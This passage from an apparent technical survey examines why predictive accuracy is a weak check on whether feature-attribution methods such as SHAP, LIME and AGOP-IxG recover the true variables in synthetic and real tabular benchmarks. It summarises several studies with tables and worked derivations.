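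Low accuracy limits recovery because a post-hoc method can only describe what the model does. If a model's accuracy on Syn1 is 50%, it has learned nothing useful about the product, and any attribution method can identify the two variables only by luck.

A model can come close to the best possible accuracy and still ignore relevant variables. Suppose a model of Syn4 uses only the four squared variables and applies the same rule to every row. It gets 82% of labels right where the squares apply and 50% where the product applies, for an average of 66%. That is 7 points below the best possible accuracy, yet the model ignores $x_1$, $x_2$ and the switch. An attribution perfectly faithful to this model would miss all three true variables in half the rows.

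A model can be as accurate as the data allow and still leave out most of the true variables. In the nonlinear additive data from 2018, the term $-100\sin(2x_1)$ is so large that a model using $x_1$ alone would predict the same label as the full formula in over 99% of rows. A faithful attribution of that model would find only one of the four variables in the answer key.

### Scoring only the rows that the model gets right

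One way to reduce the model's influence on the test is to drop the rows it gets wrong. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did this with three synthetic datasets, each with 20 variables, three classes and 5,000 rows. In the interaction dataset, each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after some noise:

$$s_0=x_0x_1+x_2,\qquad s_1=x_3x_4+x_5,\qquad s_2=x_0x_3+x_1x_4.$$

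In the answer key, each variable's share of the credit is the slope of the true score for that variable multiplied by the variable's value. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and scored the attributions only on test rows that the network had classified correctly, about 840 of 1,000 in the interaction data. AGOP-IxG, the proposed method, filters out directions in which the network's output rarely changes, then multiplies each variable's distance from its mean by the network's slope.

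The table gives averages over four runs, in percent. The first number in each pair is the share of the key's top variables that the method also ranked at the top. The second is the share of the total score that the method assigned to variables marked irrelevant in the key.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | SHAP | AGOP-IxG | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92 | 80 / 16 | 90 / 7 | 92 / 17 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 85 | 52 / 41 | 51 / 24 | 42 / 62 |
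| Interaction | 84 | 48 / 50 | 52 / 40 | 37 / 63 |

On the interaction data, SHAP gave half its total score to variables outside the key, even though the network predicted every tested row correctly. The three methods explained the same network on the same rows, so the network's accuracy can't account for the differences between their scores.

Part of SHAP's apparent error may come from the answer key, which seems to use only the winning class's score. Suppose $s_0$ is 1.0 and $s_1$ is 0.8. Raising $x_5$ by 0.3 would change the winner, but $x_5$ gets no credit in the key because it doesn't appear in $s_0$. A network that has learned to compare the classes may well use $x_5$.

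The top-variable measure appears to compare six variables per row, but each class score contains only three or four, so variables with zero credit must fill the remaining places. A method that ranked the true variables first and the others at random would match 59% or 71% of the list, depending on the class. SHAP's 48% looks better when compared with those figures than with 100%.

Katakam attributes the network's 84% accuracy to label noise because the network fitted its training labels perfectly. But a network can also memorise random labels, so a perfect fit doesn't show that its accuracy has reached the ceiling. If the inputs are standard normal, knowing the three scores would allow about 88% accuracy, so the network probably had more to learn. Excluding the rows it misclassified doesn't fully solve this problem, since a network can classify a row correctly by luck, and noise can change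 the label of a row that the network had modelled correctly.

### Better predictors don't always recover more

In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) compared predictive accuracy with recovery of variable importance for six kinds of model. Two were tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a labelled dataset as input and predict new rows without further training. Three were boosted trees, and the last was the elastic net, a linear model.

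The simulations used 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 variables, three levels of correlation and four types of formula, with 50 repetitions of each combination. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measured prediction by excess error, which is the squared error above the minimum set by the noise, divided by the target's variance. A perfect model scores zero, and predicting the mean for every row scores 80%.

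They measured three kinds of importance, each for the dataset as a whole:

- Marginal importance is how much a variable improves prediction on its own.
- Conditional importance is how much it adds once all the others are known. The test refits the model without the variable and measures how much worse it gets.
- Shapley importance averages the improvement over all groups of other variables.

The table shows the results, in percent, for targets that are sums of products. The last two columns give the share of the important variables found using each model's scores when the number to pick was known. The Shapley column covers only the datasets with ten variables, and the last row is calculated from the design.

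| Model | Excess error | Found by conditional importance | Found by Shapley importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 21.7 | 81.9 | 95.6 |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 26.5 | 81.5 | 94.8 |
| CatBoost | 40.1 | 82.9 | 95.3 |
| LightGBM | 52.4 | 80.5 | 92.3 |
| XGBoost | 55.0 | 78.9 | 88.9 |
| Elastic net | 80.8 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| Mean prediction, random picks | 80.0 | 35 | 37 |

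The elastic net can't represent a product of two variables, and it did no better than chance at either prediction or recovery. Among the other five models, accuracy had much less effect on recovery. CatBoost had nearly twice TabPFN-3's excess error but found about as many of the variables. A rough approximation of a product is enough to make both variables stand out from irrelevant ones, but accurate predictions also require the right size of effect in every row.

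In one setting, with 50 variables, 1,000 rows and a correlation of 0.9, the order reversed, and conditional importance found more of the variables with the boosted trees (75% on average) than with TabPFN-3 (about 67%) or TabICLv2 (about 57%).

The foundation models had a clear advantage on marginal importance. For a nonlinear target without products, they found 94% and 91% of the important variables, while the boosted trees found 77% to 85%. The test's design may explain part of this gap, because the boosted trees kept the settings chosen for all the variables when refitted to just one. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen left out TreeSHAP because it doesn't work on all six models, so their results don't measure how accuracy affects TreeSHAP's scores for individual rows.

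*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) reports a case in which the random forest selection criterion that found more of the informative variables led to worse predictions. The data had ten informative variables among 50, and one class was 20 times as common as the other. The paper's proposed criterion found an average of 9.4 of the ten. A criterion based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities found fewer, but led to an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.742, compared with 0.713 for the proposed criterion.

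The settings that give the best predictions may not give the best list of variables, which matters because people often choose a model's settings by its AUROC. AUROC can't be used to detect leakage, because the leaking selector in the proof by Ellinson and colleagues predicts as well as the correct one. If INVASE's penalty is too low, the list may also include irrelevant variables without much effect on AUROC.

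### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Real data can show whether accurate models agree on attributions, even though the correct attributions are unknown. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares five models on 24 real datasets. Four are tree ensembles, with average accuracies between 81.8% and 82.7%, and the fifth is logistic regression, a linear model, at 79.2%. The comparison covers only test rows where all five predicted the same label, about 68% of the total.

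Even so, the SHAP rankings often differed. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of all comparisons. The two lists of top three variables differed by at least one variable in 77% of comparisons. If exactly three variables mattered for a given row, at least one of the two lists would be wrong whenever they differed.

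In data on American defendants, for example, XGBoost and logistic regression classified the same defendants as high-risk, but feature attribution ranked prior convictions as the main reason for XGBoost's prediction and age as the main reason for logistic regression's.

The paper attributes the disagreement to the type of model, but the logistic regression was also less accurate than the tree models, and its SHAP values came from Kernel SHAP instead of TreeSHAP. Two models can also agree on a label while one gives it a 51% chance and the other 99%, and this difference affects their SHAP values.

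The tree models provide a cleaner comparison because their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other and they all used TreeSHAP. Random forest and LightGBM still had an average rank correlation of only 0.59, so near-equal accuracy didn't guarantee similar attributions, even between two tree ensembles.

A second experiment trained XGBoost twice on the same rows with different random seeds, and the two sets of attributions had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on all 20 datasets. This suggests that the two runs produced identical models, so it is weak evidence that models of the same type agree. In another comparison, attributions from pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of just 0.55.

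### When one variable is enough to predict

Accuracy is an even weaker check on attributions when variables are correlated. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, trained XGBoost on a synthetic dataset of shoppers to predict how much each spends on promotions. On test data, the model explained 96% of the variation in that spending. The answer key lists household size, number of purchases and total spending.

IMEX removes one variable at a time and flags it if the prediction changes by more than a set share of the total. Its F1 was between 46% and 47% for each of the three true variables, even though the model was highly accurate.

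Accuracy is so uninformative here because the published correlation between household size and promotional spending is 0.982. A straight line based on household size alone would explain about 96% of the variation in promotional spending, so the model could predict it well without using the other two variables. INVASE, which trains its own networks, flagged only total spending.

Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*. They trained neural networks that learn a graph of how variables depend on each other, using synthetic data with known graphs. A link in these graphs means that two variables remain related once all the others are known, which isn't the same as having a joint effect on a target. The learned links were close to random, probably because the networks were trained only to predict well.

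The networks predicted better when Dubbeldam and colleagues made them use the true graph, so the wrong links had reduced their accuracy. Someone who saw only the original score could not have known that a better one was possible. This is another reason to compare a model's score with the best achievable score, where that can be calculated.

### Turning an explanation into a predictor

Accuracy and recovery are hard to compare because they measure different things. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) propose using the explanation to make predictions, which puts it on the same scale as the model.

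For SHAP, the procedure works as follows.

1. Calculate SHAP values for a sample of training rows.
2. For each variable, sort the rows by its value into about 20 groups and average its SHAP values in each group. This gives a curve of the variable's typical effect.
3. For a new row, read each variable's effect from its curve, add up the effects, and add a constant.
4. Compare the result with the model's prediction or with the actual outcome.

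Adding up the new row's SHAP values wouldn't show whether the individual values are right, because they always sum to the model's prediction minus the average prediction. Invented scores with the same total would also pass this check.

Selbæk and Hammer tested this on 13 real datasets with four types of model. They compared SHAP and LIME with partial dependence, which sets one variable to each of its values in turn and averages the model's predictions over the data. The first column shows how much of the variation in the model's predictions each explanation reproduced. The second shows how well each explanation predicted the actual labels in the classification datasets.

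| Predictor | Share of model's variation | AUROC for actual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model itself | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 80% | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence curves | 70% | 0.890 |
| LIME curves | 54% | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves predicted the labels almost as well as the model did, but so did an additive model fitted directly to the data. Predicting well on these datasets evidently doesn't require many interactions, so they are a poor test of whether an explanation conveys interactions.

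On a pure product, the curves fail completely. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, where the variables are independent with mean zero, so that neither affects the average prediction by itself. Let $a(x)=a_0+a_1(x_1)+a_2(x_2)$ be any additive explanation. The average of $x_1x_2\,a(x)$ is zero, because each term leaves at least one factor free to average out. The squared error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1x_2-a(x))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[x_1^2x_2^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(x)^2\bigr].$$

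Any nonzero curve adds to the error, so the best additive explanation is zero everywhere and reproduces none of the variation.

Exact Shapley values still identify both variables of this product in every row, giving each a score of $\tfrac12x_1x_2$. Among rows with the same $x_1$, these scores are positive when $x_2$ has the same sign as $x_1$ and negative when it has the opposite sign, so they average to zero and the curve is flat. An attribution that recovers the variables perfectly on Syn1 would therefore get zero on this test.

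On Syn4, the same test can't distinguish a good row-by-row explanation from one that uses the same variables for every row. The variance of $U$ is 4.5, and the best additive curves are $\tfrac12(x_j^2-1)$ for the four squared variables and zero for the rest. These curves account for a variance of 2, or 44% of the total. Exact Shapley values produce these curves, but so would an explanation that gave every row the same four curves and left out $x_1$, $x_2$ and the switch.

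The ranking of methods also depends on whether the variables are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence curves give the best additive approximation of a model when its variables are independent. Partial dependence beat SHAP in all five of their synthetic designs with independent variables, but only by 0.5 percentage points on average. SHAP's lead of almost 10 points on real data is therefore weak evidence of how the methods rank on benchmarks like Syn1 to Syn6, whose variables are independent.

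### Separating the model, the method and the answer key

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the error in an importance score into two parts:

$$\text{true}-\text{estimated}=(\text{true}-\text{model's exact})+(\text{model's exact}-\text{estimated}).$$

The first part comes from the model and the second from the calculation. Their experiments, like most benchmarks, measured only the total. A model's accuracy is evidence about the first part alone, and that evidence is incomplete because a model can ignore a true variable and lose little accuracy.

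Oh's comparison of true functions with fitted models gives some idea of the first part, and Liu and colleagues' comparison of estimated and exact scores gives some idea of the second.

Both parts assume a definition of "true" importance, and a benchmark's answer key may use a different one. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the target is a product $ZW$ plus noise, and a third variable, $Q$, is correlated with $Z$ but doesn't appear in the formula. All three variables have zero marginal importance, but conditional importance is positive for $Z$ and $W$ and zero for $Q$.

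Shapley importance gives $Q$ some credit, because $Q$ helps to predict the product when $W$ is known and $Z$ isn't. If the correlation between $Q$ and $Z$ is 0.9, $W$ gets 63.5% of the credit, $Z$ gets 23% and $Q$ gets 13.5%. The top two variables would still match a key that lists only $Z$ and $W$. But a measure of how much credit goes to irrelevant variables, like the one in Katakam's benchmark, would count $Q$'s 13.5% as an error, and a more accurate model wouldn't remove that error.
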